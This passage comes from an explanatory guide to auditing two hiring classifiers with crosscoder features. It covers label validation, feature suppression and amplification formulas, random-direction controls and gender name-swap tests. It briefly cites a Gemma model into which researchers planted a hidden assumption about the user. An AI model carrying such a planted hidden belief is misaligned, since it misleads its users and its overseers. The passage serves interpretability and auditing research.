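The first check is to test the feature's label on new applications. With over 100,000 features, some will fit a set of texts by chance, so the texts that suggested the label can't also confirm it. The new applications should include career breaks described in other words ("I spent two years caring for my father") and the same words without a career break ("I fixed the brakes after a break-in"). If the feature is active only on the second kind, it responds to the words rather than the concept.

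Next, the auditor changes the feature inside B and measures the effect on the score $z_{\text{invite}} - z_{\text{reject}}$. If $v$ is the feature's decoder vector in B, scaled to a length of 1, these two formulas suppress and amplify it in an activation $a$:

$$a_{\text{suppressed}} = a - (a \cdot v)\,v, \qquad a_{\text{amplified}} = a + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Batra and colleagues suppress a feature in every layer, because later layers might otherwise restore it. The auditor should do the same with a few random directions and unrelated features, and check that the scores of applications without a career break barely change. Very strong amplification can disrupt any model, so an effect that appears only at extreme values of $\alpha$ is weak evidence.

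If the feature seems to concern gender, the auditor also has to test it with name-gender pairs, measuring B's swap effect first normally and then with the feature suppressed in both applications. In the earlier example, B's mean swap effect was 0.31. If it falls to 0.05 with the feature suppressed but stays near 0.30 with random directions suppressed, most of the effect depends on the feature. If it stays near 0.31 with the feature suppressed, B may represent gender along this direction without using it for the decision, or gender may also affect the decision by a second route. Swapping names within a gender is again a useful control.

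This test has to include classifier A, because only the swap's effect on A can show whether A ignores gender. A gender feature exclusive to B doesn't show this, since A may represent gender through several shared features.

There seems to be no published study that uses a crosscoder to compare how two models treat gender or first names. The closest case is the Gemma model with a hidden assumption about the user, but Kempf and colleagues tried only output-based methods on it. This model would be a good first test for a crosscoder because the researchers who planted the assumption know what the crosscoder should find.
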